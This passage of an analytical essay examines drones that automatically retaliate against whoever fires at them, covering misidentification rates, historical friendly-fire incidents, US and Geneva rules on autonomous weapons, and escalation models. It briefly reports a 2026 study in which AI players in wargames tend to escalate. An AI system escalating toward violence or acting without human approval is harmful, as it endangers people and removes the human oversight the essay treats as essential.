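The identity check helps most, even though it is far from perfect. Of every 100 people the group designates, 52 are enemies who shot the drone and 48 are not. The check passes about 47 of the 52 and about 10 of the 48, so about 47 of the 57 people who pass are correctly designated. Perfect gunshot detection helps less because it removes only one kind of mistake, while the identity check can catch mistakes from every earlier step.

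This works only if the check uses new information. A check for a rifle would pass the farmer, the policeman and most other shooters, which is why the last row is so much lower. The better check also misses about 5 of the 52 enemies, and 10 of the 57 people it passes would be wrong targets, which is still far too many for a rule that kills people.

A commander could instead switch the rule on only where everyone on the ground is an enemy soldier, so drones that picked the wrong person would still hit an enemy. But the shot would then provide little information beyond the rough location of one soldier.

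### An airliner in 1988

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both civilian and military aircraft. The airliner was climbing along a commercial route and transmitting a civilian code, but the crew took it for an F-14 fighter coming to attack them.

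Most of the errors were human. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis combat system had worked as designed and that its recordings showed the aircraft climbing, though some of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. One operator also reported a military IFF code. He had probably left his equipment pointed at the airfield after the airliner flew on, so it may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. After someone called the contact an F-14, the crew tended to interpret new information as supporting that belief.

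The equipment contributed in a smaller way. The main displays didn't show directly whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so the crew had to compare altitude readings during a gunfight. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. The ship sent several radio warnings, but most went out on a military frequency that airliners don't monitor, and the crew took the lack of an answer as another sign of a threat.

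Software might have avoided the worst of these errors, because comparing two altitude readings is easy for a computer. But a program that treated an aircraft as hostile if it approached from a military airfield during a fight and didn't answer warnings would have reached the same conclusion as the crew, and faster. The captain of a nearby US frigate, the *Sides*, judged that the aircraft wasn't a threat.

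### Patriot in 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The first error was in the Patriot's software, which classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because of how the jet was flying. A British inquiry found that the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad. The Tornado also didn't respond to the battery's IFF signal, probably because its IFF equipment had failed.

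The soldiers could have stopped the launch, but they had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. They also lacked a set of IFF codes and a full link to their headquarters, which might have helped them identify the Tornado as friendly. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

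A US F-16 pilot was warned that a radar had locked on to him, and he fired a missile at the radar, which belonged to an American Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt. The pilot did roughly what an automatic retaliation rule would do, treating a signal of attack as proof that its source was an enemy.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy Hornet over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Scharre's earlier book, *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers made ready without meaning to fire, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired as soon as they were ready. The human error was about the battery's settings, and nobody on the ground had identified the Hornet.

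These mistakes were more likely because friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later counted about 41,000 coalition flights in the campaign and nine ballistic missile attacks. At that ratio, even a system that rarely misclassified friendly aircraft could produce more false targets than real ones. The same problem arises at the orchard, on a smaller scale, if most of the armed people nearby are farmers and police.

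Such defences are common because some attacks are too fast for a human to answer. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) reports that at least 30 countries had systems with supervised autonomous modes for such attacks. These systems protect bases and vehicles, often with people inside, whereas the five remaining drones may not be protecting anyone.

### The Red Sea and Kuwait

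Newer equipment hasn't ended these mistakes. Shortly before 2 a.m. local time on 22 December 2024, the US cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 Super Hornet over the Red Sea during an attack by Yemen's Houthi movement. The crew ejected and survived. A second missile passed within one or two plane-lengths of another Super Hornet.

According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the ship's IFF equipment had been failing for weeks, and its data link with other ships and aircraft had been dropping out, including for about three hours earlier that evening. The two jets appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly", and people on the ship believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. The Washington Times (2025) reported that new operators had just come on duty and didn't know the IFF was malfunctioning. They therefore had no reason to suspect a fault when the jets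 gave no IFF reply. The ship identified the first jet as a Houthi anti-ship missile.

The investigation still blamed the captain's decision, because he had other information that should have stopped him. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), stresses too little joint training and "forceful backup", meaning that people on the ship didn't challenge the mistake firmly enough. Human supervision failed even after the first launch, when someone radioed "Stop shooting at us" but an officer responsible for the wider group didn't order a cease-fire for almost five minutes.

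A less clear case comes from the 2026 war with Iran. On the morning of 2 March local time, three US F-15E jets were lost over Kuwait during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from the US command in the region, says that Kuwaiti air defences shot them down by mistake. All six crew members survived. Unnamed sources soon blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter, according to AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, and by May Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) stated this as fact. If that is right, a pilot in a modern jet attacked three allied aircraft, and there is no public evidence that software chose the targets.

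Early in the same war, an Iranian drone killed six US soldiers in Kuwait. A US Army investigation found that the drone had evaded the defences (ABC News, *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses*, 2026). Defenders who become slower to fire after hitting friendly forces may let the next real attack through.

### Would a person do better?

A supporter of automatic retaliation could point out that people made many of the mistakes above. People also misidentify targets with little help from machines. By October 2025, Russia had lost at least 17 of its own aircraft to friendly fire since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, according to NV's *Russian Ka-52 shot down by its own forces, crew killed* (2025). The latest was a helicopter that a Russian fighter pilot reportedly mistook for a drone. If software made half as many mistakes as soldiers do, requiring human approval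 could lead to more deaths.

This objection is serious, but the cases can't settle it because they are all failures, and nobody reports the thousands of times a crew correctly held its fire. A fair test would give human operators and software the same recordings and the same time to decide. The recordings would show a realistic mix of people, most of them not enemies. The test would count the friends and civilians each wrongly designated as enemies, the enemies each missed, and how often each gave "can't tell" as the answer. It should also test operators using the software's advice, since human approval normally works that way.

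The test should also account for the drones' ability to wait. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* notes that the law judges attackers by the information reasonably available to them, so it holds a pilot flying past to a lower standard than a soldier in the same trench. Since the drones can often wait, comparing them with a frightened soldier who has to fire at once would make the software look better than it should. The test should instead compare the software with an operator who watches the same video from a safe post and has as long to decide as the drones can wait.

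Drones could also make more mistakes than soldiers despite a lower error rate, if they make more decisions. If soldiers wrongly fire in 5% of 100 encounters, they make 5 mistakes. If drones wrongly fire in 3% of encounters but are cheap enough to be present at 1,000 of them, they make 30. Software also tends to repeat its mistakes. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that after the incident, the US Navy found a software problem affecting IFF across its surface fleet. Two captains looking at the same airliner in 1988 reached different conclusions, but two copies of the same program would rarely do so with the same data.

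There isn't enough evidence to say that people would always identify the shooter better than software would. On a clear day against uniformed troops, software may well be as accurate as a person. In the orchard, the operator has an advantage because she can use information nobody thought to program, such as a call from the village policeman saying he has just shot at a drone.

### Provoking the drones on purpose

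An opponent who knew that the drones attack whoever seems to have fired could try to turn them on a third party, such as a neighbouring village, a peacekeeping patrol or an ally's checkpoint, by staging or imitating an attack that seems to come from it. The opponent wouldn't need to break into the software, which would be working as its designers intended.

Such a trick could be attractive because it takes little effort and could do serious harm to the drones' side. Its drones would have killed the villagers, and its government would have to explain why. Exposing the deception later would not undo the deaths, and by then the village might have turned against the army. Even if the trick failed 19 times out of 20, it could still be worth trying if each attempt took little more than a few bullets.

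Confusion can produce a similar result without any staging. In an interview that Iranian state television aired on 17 June 2026, three Iranian pilots said that their raid on a US base in Kuwait had caused the confusion in which a Kuwaiti jet shot down the three American F-15Es. *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (Binnie, 2026) reports this as the pilots' claim, which they had an obvious reason to make. Others could learn from the result even if the pilots hadn't planned it.

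People fall for staged attacks too, but they can become suspicious. An operator might ask why anyone would shoot at drones from the middle of a market, or notice that this is the third such shot in a week and that each came from beside a different checkpoint. Designers could program the software to check for some of these warning signs, but an opponent who can watch how the drones react can look for a case the designers missed. Keeping the rule secret or varying it would make such cases harder to find, but it would also make it harder for friendly troops and the villagers to know what might get them killed.

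## What do governments allow?

US policy doesn't forbid a drone group that hunts gunmen by itself, but senior officials would have to approve the weapon before formal development began and again before troops could use it. No treaty deals specifically with such weapons. On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to spend two more years working on an international instrument, without deciding whether it will be binding.

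### What the Pentagon requires

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't define "appropriate". US diplomats said in 2016 that this vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

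The directive therefore doesn't require a person to approve each attack. It has a category for weapons that can attack without further input from an operator, and a procedure for approving them. A Pentagon official nevertheless claimed in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop".

In the senior review, two under secretaries of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a similar panel must approve it before troops receive it. Before development, the officials check that the design keeps attacks within the time and area the commander intended and accounts for the risk to people who aren't targets. Both panels look at testing against an enemy's likely tricks. For the reply rule, those tricks would include firing at a drone from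 beside a neutral checkpoint.

A group that designated the wrong person about half the time, as in the earlier example, should fail this review. But designers only have to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, and the directive gives no figure for "acceptable". The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

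The drones would need the review even if they were delivered with the reply rule switched off, because any weapon with an autonomous mode needs one. Adding the rule later to drones that had always waited for approval would also require a review. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a specific group that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a general class of targets, so the operator could not make the drones semi-autonomous by selecting "anyone who shoots at us" before take-off.

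Just Security describes a harder case in which an operator sends drones after a particular tank formation, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then search the area for the individual tanks. The same doubt would arise if the operator selected two armed men in the orchard and they ran into separate houses.

### Defending a drone against a missile

Some autonomous weapons don't need the senior review. One exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles by attacking materiel targets, meaning equipment rather than people. The exemption would probably apply if drone 5 destroyed a missile flying towards drone 4, because the missile is equipment, destroying it protects a deployed drone, and the operator can call off the attack.

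An attack on the rifleman would not fit because he is a person, however closely the operator was watching. If the rifleman is already running away, it is also doubtful that killing him would defend anything.

The rules are less clear about the truck that launched the missile. A neighbouring exemption, for crewed bases and vehicles, covers only local defence to intercept urgent or massed attacks. The exemption for uncrewed vehicles doesn't state that limit. Read literally, it might let the drones go after the truck, even with a driver inside, though the Pentagon may interpret it more narrowly.

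Applied to the six drones, the directive gives roughly these results:

| What the drones do | Do they need a senior review? |
|---|---|
| Follow the rifleman and attack only if the operator selects him | No, if they have no autonomous mode |
| Destroy an incoming missile while the operator can stop them | Probably not |
| Attack the truck that launched it while the operator can stop them | Perhaps not |
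| Destroy an incoming missile when nobody can stop them | Yes |
| Attack the rifleman without approval, supervised or not | Yes |

The reviewers can approve a weapon marked "yes" in the table, so it isn't necessarily illegal. Exempt weapons, marked "no", still need testing and a legal review.

### When the radio link fails

If jamming cut the drones off from their operator mid-flight and they kept attacking missiles, they would probably no longer qualify for the exemption. The exemption requires an operator who can intervene and end an attack even when the weapon fails, and the directive counts jamming as a cause of failure.

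The directive's 2012 version barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft from selecting new targets when communications failed. The 2023 version has no such clause. Its nearest equivalent is a general rule that a weapon must complete its attacks within the time, area and other limits its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from the operator before continuing. A weapon that has lost communications can't get that input, so it would have to stop.

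This rule might not protect the farmer. If a commander had switched on automatic retaliation for the whole day within a kilometre of the road, an attack on the farmer at noon would be inside those limits, with or without a radio link.

Even without that clause, drones that picked their own targets whenever they lost contact would need the senior review, because they would have an autonomous mode.

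### The revision ordered in 2026

A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the 2023 directive within 90 days, or by early September. Just Security still described the update as pending in late July, and there seems to be no later public report that the Pentagon has issued it. The 2023 text therefore remains the best guide to US policy.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected to the hurry in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 12 June. Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to the deaths of friendly troops and civilians. He also feared that adversaries would deliberately cause such incidents so that the host country would restrict or end US access to its bases. A staged shot near the orchard could have this effect if the drones then killed villagers in an allied country.

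Michael Horowitz, whose job at the Pentagon in 2022 was to update the directive, told NOTUS that he was less worried because he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons. But reliability would not fix a reply rule, because drones that reliably attacked whoever shot at them would also attack the farmer. Horowitz did want Congress to write into law that humans have the central role in decisions on force.

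The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft defence bill on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would require autonomous weapons to allow human supervision, include a way to stop an attack, and have fail-safes that let a person take manual control. The weapons would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target, which would help investigators find out why drones had attacked a particular person. The Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses.

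These requirements would make it hard to justify drones that kept pursuing targets after losing their radio link. However, the summary of the draft mentions no requirement for human approval of each attack, and the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The office that would oversee testing faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it in June, and committee drafts can change a great deal before becoming law.

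The Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets in April without announcing it. Bloomberg obtained the document, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. Human monitoring is closer to supervision than to approval, so automatic retaliation would fit this description.

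The chapter describes weapons that may come later and warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. It doesn't authorise any commander to turn on automatic retaliation. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That is consistent with the chapter if the Pentagon was describing current practice and the chapter describes future weapons.

### What the experts in Geneva agreed

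The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, the convention's expert group adopted a "set of elements of an instrument", which could become the basis of a treaty but doesn't bind anyone.

The experts affirmed that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). A few days later, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the group's text to other diplomats. He said the text specifies how people exercise this control but did not list the measures, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

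Under an earlier draft, the expert group's *Rolling text* (2025) as it stood that December, states were to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a weapon could carry out autonomously. They were also to confine the weapon to a defined perimeter, use it only against military objects, and ensure that it could not significantly change its own mission without human intervention. It is unclear how much of this wording survived, so the draft is better evidence of what governments discussed than of what they agreed.

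The restriction to military objects would apparently have ruled out attacking the rifleman, because he is a person. It is less clear how the clause on changing the mission applies. Drones that go from watching a road to hunting a man seem to have changed their mission significantly, but a supporter could reply that the hunt had been part of the mission since an officer switched on the rule at dawn.

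Human Rights Watch reports that Russia, the United States and some others weakened the final text. It no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, and it covers only the law of armed conflict instead of all international law. If the two states at the disputed border are at peace, human rights law would normally govern whether the drones may kill the man, so the experts' text would give him no extra protection.

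The definition the experts adopted is also broad because it covers weapons and other components "operating together". In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari points out that the parts of such a system can change with the circumstances. Drone 2 might hear one shot, drone 6 find the shooter and drone 4 attack him, and the drones might swap roles after the next shot.

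The definition also depends on what a system can do. Sari argues that equipment that isn't itself a weapon could therefore count as part of one just because it can feed data into an attack, and might then need a legal review. A microphone at the border post could be an example. Read literally, the definition might even cover drones that can attack by themselves but that their commander has set to wait for approval.

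### Two more years of talks

At a review conference that ended on 21 November, the convention's members gave the expert group a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, according to the Turkish news outlet Anews. The members settled on the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", the conference's president said in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

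Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had formally proposed negotiating a treaty. Austria had warned in September that more discussion without a mandate to negotiate would not resolve the remaining disputes. The convention works by consensus, so one country can block a proposal.

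Supporters of a treaty could pursue one elsewhere. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) points out that governments have also made treaties outside the usual forums before, including the bans on antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions. But the countries most likely to build retaliating drones might refuse to join such a treaty.

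### Where other governments stand

Russia's position would leave it almost free to use a reply rule. Its delegate said in September that existing law fully applies to such weapons and that he saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. He called human control important, but wanted each state to decide what form it takes. Russia could therefore count switching on the rule at dawn as enough human control.

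The United States relies on a similar argument about existing law and also claims a humanitarian benefit. In a 2018 paper, it argued that automated targeting can make strikes on military objectives more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians (Congressional Research Service, 2024). This argument is much stronger when the target is a missile or a tank than when it is a man in an orchard, because greater accuracy doesn't help if the drones have chosen the wrong person.

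China has at times supported a new treaty, but it wanted to restrict only the use of autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's 2021 list of supporters. Under such a treaty, China could still develop and store drones programmed to retaliate automatically, and other countries would have to trust it not to turn that function on. In September 2026, its delegate asked only for a further mandate that everyone could accept.

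Britain also welcomed the experts' text in September and asked for a mandate with broad support. Its delegate did not call for a binding treaty or discuss weapons that add their own targets.

Human Rights Watch named Israel, Russia, the United States and India as the four countries mainly responsible for blocking treaty negotiations in 2021. A government can reject a treaty and still set strict rules for its own forces, so Israel's opposition to binding rules doesn't show that it would let drones hunt a gunman without human approval.

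Ukraine's policy is the hardest to establish. In the published accounts of its drone groups, an operator usually chooses the target, but the unconfirmed report from Chasiv Yar describes drones that selected Russian soldiers as targets without an operator. Even if both are accurate, they describe what particular units did, not what Ukraine's rules permit.

### The ICRC's proposed ban

The ICRC published a working paper in August 2026 on what a binding treaty should contain. Anews reported that after the November conference, the ICRC again called for a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and for restrictions on all others.

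The first of these bans might cover even a reply rule limited to attacking equipment, because nobody can know in advance what will fire at the drones or what will be next to it. The effects of destroying an incoming missile in the air are easier to predict, since the attack happens close to the drone and only when a missile is coming. The ICRC's proposal would probably allow that, subject to restrictions.

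The ICRC and the Pentagon both treat attacks on people differently from attacks on equipment. The Pentagon's directive requires senior officials to approve any drone group that targets people, and the ICRC's proposed treaty would ban such groups. A truck that launched a missile would be hard to classify under either approach, because the drones would be aiming at equipment but could kill the driver.

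## Could an automatic reply start a wider fight?

An automatic reply could turn one shot into a border clash, mainly because the drones could kill someone before any commander had heard about the shot. A war between the two states is much less likely, because it would normally take decisions by their governments, and governments have often done little about the loss of a drone. But in those cases people had time to think before responding, which an automatic reply would not allow.

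### From one shot to a border clash

Suppose the man in the orchard is a policeman from the neighbouring state who thinks drone 3 has flown into his country. He shoots it down at 6:10. Within a minute, drone 5 finds him and kills him with its bomb. His colleagues at a border post 400 metres away didn't see drone 3 fall, but they see the explosion and fire a machine gun at the other drones. The software counts this as another hostile act, and drone 2 bombs the post. The post's commander, who has now lost three men, calls for mortar fire on the hut where the operator is sitting.

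Both sides are answering real attacks, so each can honestly say that the other started it. The operator's army has a record of someone shooting at its drone, while the neighbour's army knows that someone bombed and killed a policeman, but not why. A phone call about the lost drone at 6:11 might have settled the matter, but the two defence ministers don't hear about the fighting until 7:00, when people on both sides are already dead.

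The chain could also begin with a false report of gunfire or a staged shot.

So far this is a local chain of reprisals between a drone group, a border post and a few mortars, and it could end within hours. It would become a war between states only if the governments sent in other units, struck elsewhere or refused to stop. Governments sometimes do this even when no automated weapons are involved. On 28 May 2025, Thai and Cambodian soldiers briefly exchanged fire at a disputed stretch of border, killing one Cambodian soldier. The two governments then had eight weeks to settle the dispute and failed. Five days of fighting in July killed dozens of people and drove about 300,000 from their homes. Time to think doesn't guarantee peace, but ministers need it to try to stop the first clash.

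### How many attacks would follow

A simple model shows how much depends on each side's readiness to reply. Count every attack as one engagement, whether it is a rifle shot at a drone or a bomb on a border post, and suppose that each engagement triggers m further engagements on average. The first one then triggers m, those trigger m² between them, and so on. If m is below 1, the expected total, including the first engagement, is

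1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1 / (1 − m)

At m = 0.5 the expected total is 2 engagements, at m = 0.9 it is 10, and at m = 0.99 it is 100, so a small change in m matters much more when m is already close to 1. At m = 1 or more, the expected total has no limit. Some chains would still die out by chance, but only exhausted stocks or human intervention would reliably stop the rest. Epidemiologists use the same calculation for disease outbreaks, counting infections instead of engagements.

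An army could use the reply rule for weeks, see only a few incidents, most of them short, and wrongly conclude that the rule was safe. If replies occur independently and at random (a Poisson distribution), about 41% of chains at m = 0.9 end with the first engagement. The average is still 10 engagements per chain because a minority of chains are very long.

The two sides may also differ in how readily they reply. Suppose the drones' side answers each enemy engagement with a engagements on average, and the other side answers each of those with b. If a × b is below 1, the expected total, counting the shot at drone 3, is

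(1 + a) / (1 − a × b)

If a = 1.5 and b = 0.4, the total is about 6. If the neighbour's officers hold their men back and b falls to 0.1, the total is about 3. A patient army can therefore end the chain even against an automatic one, but only by leaving most attacks on its own people unanswered, which few armies would do for long.

Several features of a reply rule would raise m. If the software treats aiming a rifle or jamming a radio as an attack, it will reply to more of the routine actions of the neighbour's soldiers. False reports of gunfire also lead to more replies. Killing people probably draws more replies than damaging equipment does. Pursuit takes the drones past other armed people, who may shoot at them too. If the group tells a second group whom it has designated as hostile, both can reply to the same shot.

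A fast exchange leaves no time for anyone to explain or apologise. If each round takes 30 seconds and a commander needs ten minutes to find out and intervene, there is time for 20 rounds. At m = 0.9, about nine of the expected ten engagements would be over before she could act.

However, if the five remaining drones carry one bomb each, they can drop only five. A long chain of retaliation needs other forces to join in, so the main danger from a small group is that it will draw them into the fight.

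The model keeps m constant, although in a real clash m might fall as soldiers take cover or rise as more people die. It counts a rifle shot and a mortar barrage equally. It also ignores governments, which can stop a fight that would have continued or order an invasion that local replies alone would not have produced. There seems to be no published estimate of m for any real border, so the model can't predict how large a clash would be.

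### When machines face machines

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) describes a hypothetical severe political crisis in which two states have placed swarms of autonomous weapons close to each other. If one swarm attacks, the other may have only a split second to evade or strike back before it is destroyed, so its software has to react to the first sign of an attack. That sign could be false. Sunlight might look like a rocket's flame, a drone might malfunction, or the other swarm might move suddenly for a harmless reason. Neither state can test beforehand how its software will interact with the enemy's.

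Runaway interactions between programs already happen in commerce. Altmann and Sauer recount that in 2011, two sellers' pricing programs drove the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million on Amazon. One program set its price just below the other seller's, and the other set its price about 27% above the first. Neither rule looks dangerous alone, but together they raised the price by more than a quarter in every round until one of the sellers noticed. In the model's terms, a × b was above 1 even though one of the two numbers was slightly below 1.

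When automated trading helped to cause a stock market crash on 6 May 2010, "circuit breakers" suspended trading. Nobody can impose such a pause on two armies, as a stock exchange can on its traders. Altmann and Sauer also point to the false warnings of nuclear attack that both superpowers received during the Cold War. People had time to check them because even the fastest missiles would have taken 10 to 30 minutes to arrive. If a drone group replies within seconds, people have no time to check whether the attack is real.

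These comparisons show that a runaway exchange is possible, but not that it is likely. The number of bombs the drones carry limits how long they can keep attacking, whereas prices can rise for weeks at no cost. Designers can also program swarms to fly away from a suspected attack, which would keep two such swarms from starting a war.

Altmann and Sauer think their mechanism would not operate against an opponent without autonomous weapons, which would seem to exclude the orchard case, where only one side has them. But the policemen at the border post could still fire a machine gun, and their army could fire mortars. With humans replying, the exchange would be slower and commanders would have more chances to stop it, but it could still happen.

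James Johnson (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that drone swarms could help to find and attack the missile launchers, submarines and radars on which a country's nuclear deterrent depends. A government that feared losing its nuclear weapons might use them first, even if the drones couldn't carry out such an attack. Johnson also expects autonomous weapons to be a tempting way to wear down a stronger rival, because they are cheap and their rules of engagement are ambiguous. He warns that combat at machine speed could become too fast for people to control or even understand.

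Johnson's point about perception applies to six small drones over a village road. If they chase a gunman past an air defence radar, the radar's crew can't tell whether the drones are after him or the radar, and may reasonably assume the radar is the target. Johnson's discussion of submarines is less relevant, because these drones don't threaten them, and he acknowledges that experts disagree about whether drones could find submarines at all.

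CNAS (2021) warns that if combat became too fast for people, they might lose control of escalation and find it much harder to end a war. At the border, both governments might order a cease-fire at 7:05, but a drone that had lost its radio link wouldn't receive the order.

### Who would have gone to war?

If the drones' reply led to a war, it might be hard to say who had decided to fight it. Phillips (2021), in *The Automation of Authority*, imagines a state that deploys an autonomous system in peacetime to watch for threats. The system finds a real one and attacks, and the government learns of it afterwards. Phillips asks, "Who went to war here?" Just war theory traditionally allows only a proper authority, usually a legitimate state, to start a war, but the government in this example could hardly have decided on an attack it didn't know about.

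Phillips doubts that a state's advance authorisation is enough for the system to act in its name. On one account of proper authority, the people in whose name a war is fought must be able to veto it, and they can't veto something that happens before they hear of it. He thinks states may have to reconsider this principle, since a war could be just in every other respect, and he doesn't conclude that they must ban such weapons.

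At the orchard, the officer who switched on the reply rule had authority to defend her unit but not to start a war with the neighbouring state. Requiring a minister to approve the rule would help, but the minister, like the officer, would be deciding before any attack happened.

Phillips's example also differs from the orchard in important ways. He concentrates on conflicts with armed groups rather than between states, and his system searches for threats instead of responding to a shot. One bomb in reply to one bullet isn't obviously a war, but his objection becomes serious if the replies continue and the government ends up in a conflict it never chose.

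Phillips also discusses Heather Roff's 2015 argument that a state can't justify lethal force when an aggressor has so far damaged only the state's machines. Phillips answers that the state may be defending its territory as well as its property. That answer is weaker at a border where both states claim the land.

Roff also argues that a state must count the harm from later rounds of fighting, including the resentment and arms races that autonomous weapons might cause. Phillips expects oversight in democracies to prevent rash use, and he points out that any unequal fight breeds resentment. But even if Roff's predictions are wrong, a state would still need to count later rounds, because a reply that seems worthwhile on its own may not be if nine more engagements are likely to follow.

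### What wargames have found

Most evidence on whether uncrewed or autonomous weapons escalate a crisis comes from wargames, in which people play out an invented conflict. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), from the American research institute RAND, describes a wargame in which the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. To show resolve, players also changed how much autonomy their systems had. An army might likewise switch on automatic retaliation to warn its neighbour.

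RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm a conflict. If the border post stopped shooting and sent out a man with a white cloth, the operator would probably understand the gesture, but the software might detect only a person leaving a building that shots had just come from.

RAND calls its report exploratory, and these findings come from one game. One game can show that unintended escalation is possible, but not how often it would happen or whether the same players would have escalated with slower weapons.

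For *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran war games in which national security professionals faced similar crises. In some games the opponent shot down a drone, and in others a crewed aircraft. The players reacted with more restraint when they lost a drone. Lin-Greenberg checked the result with a survey experiment and calls the pattern "remote-controlled restraint". A lost drone leaves no dead or captured crew, so leaders face less pressure to hit back.

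His games are better evidence than RAND's of how losing a drone affects a crisis, because he varied whether the aircraft had a crew. But the restraint he found came from players who could choose how to respond, and a drone group that retaliates automatically would not give them that choice.

Other recent games test different things. In 2023, CSIS, a Washington think tank, ran crisis games as a randomised trial with experienced players. Its report, *Algorithmic Stability*, says that claims about AI making crises less stable had gone largely untested. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) used AI players for two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute, and concluded that nobody knows why such players tend to escalate. With a reply rule, at least one source of escalation is obvious, because someone has programmed the drones to attack.

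### The strike that Trump called off

On 20 June 2019, Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down a US Navy surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz with a surface-to-air missile. The drone had the wingspan of an airliner and cost more than $100 million. The United States said the drone had been in international airspace, and Iran said it had entered Iranian airspace.

President Donald Trump approved strikes on Iranian targets such as radars and missile batteries, then called them off shortly before they were due. He said he had asked how many people would die, was told about 150, and decided that this was out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed drone. He added that it would have made a big difference if someone had been on board. An Iranian commander said that a US aircraft carrying 35 people had been flying nearby and that Iran had chosen not to shoot at it. If both men gave their real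 reasons, each side held back because it considered killing people more serious than destroying a machine.

If other drones had been flying with the one Iran shot down, with orders to destroy any launcher that fired at them, the missile crew might have been dead within minutes. Trump would have had no chance to call off the strike. Iran's leaders would have lost their main reason for restraint, because they would have had to decide how to respond to the deaths of their own soldiers.

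The strongest reason to doubt that uncrewed aircraft would still calm a crisis under an automatic-reply rule is that the reply can kill people. Lin-Greenberg's result concerns crises in which a side has lost only a machine. Once the drones kill the policeman in the orchard, the neighbouring state has lost a person, and its leaders are in the position of the wargame players whose crewed aircraft was shot down.

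A clash over Israel and Syria in February 2018 followed roughly this path, although people made the decisions. Israel shot down an Iranian drone that had entered its airspace. The clash might have ended there, but Israel then bombed the site in Syria from which the Iranians had controlled the drone. Syrian air defences shot down one of the Israeli jets, whose two crew members ejected, and Israel struck about a dozen more Syrian and Iranian targets. The fighting then stopped without leading to war, even though Israel had lost a crewed jet.

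In other cases, governments answered the loss of a drone with diplomacy. China seized a US underwater drone in December 2016 and returned it within days. In March 2023, a Russian fighter collided with an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, and the Reaper crashed. The United States protested and resumed its flights. These cases involve nuclear-armed powers with good reasons to avoid a fight, so they may be a poor guide to how two smaller states that claim the same land would respond.

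### Would the drones deter anyone?

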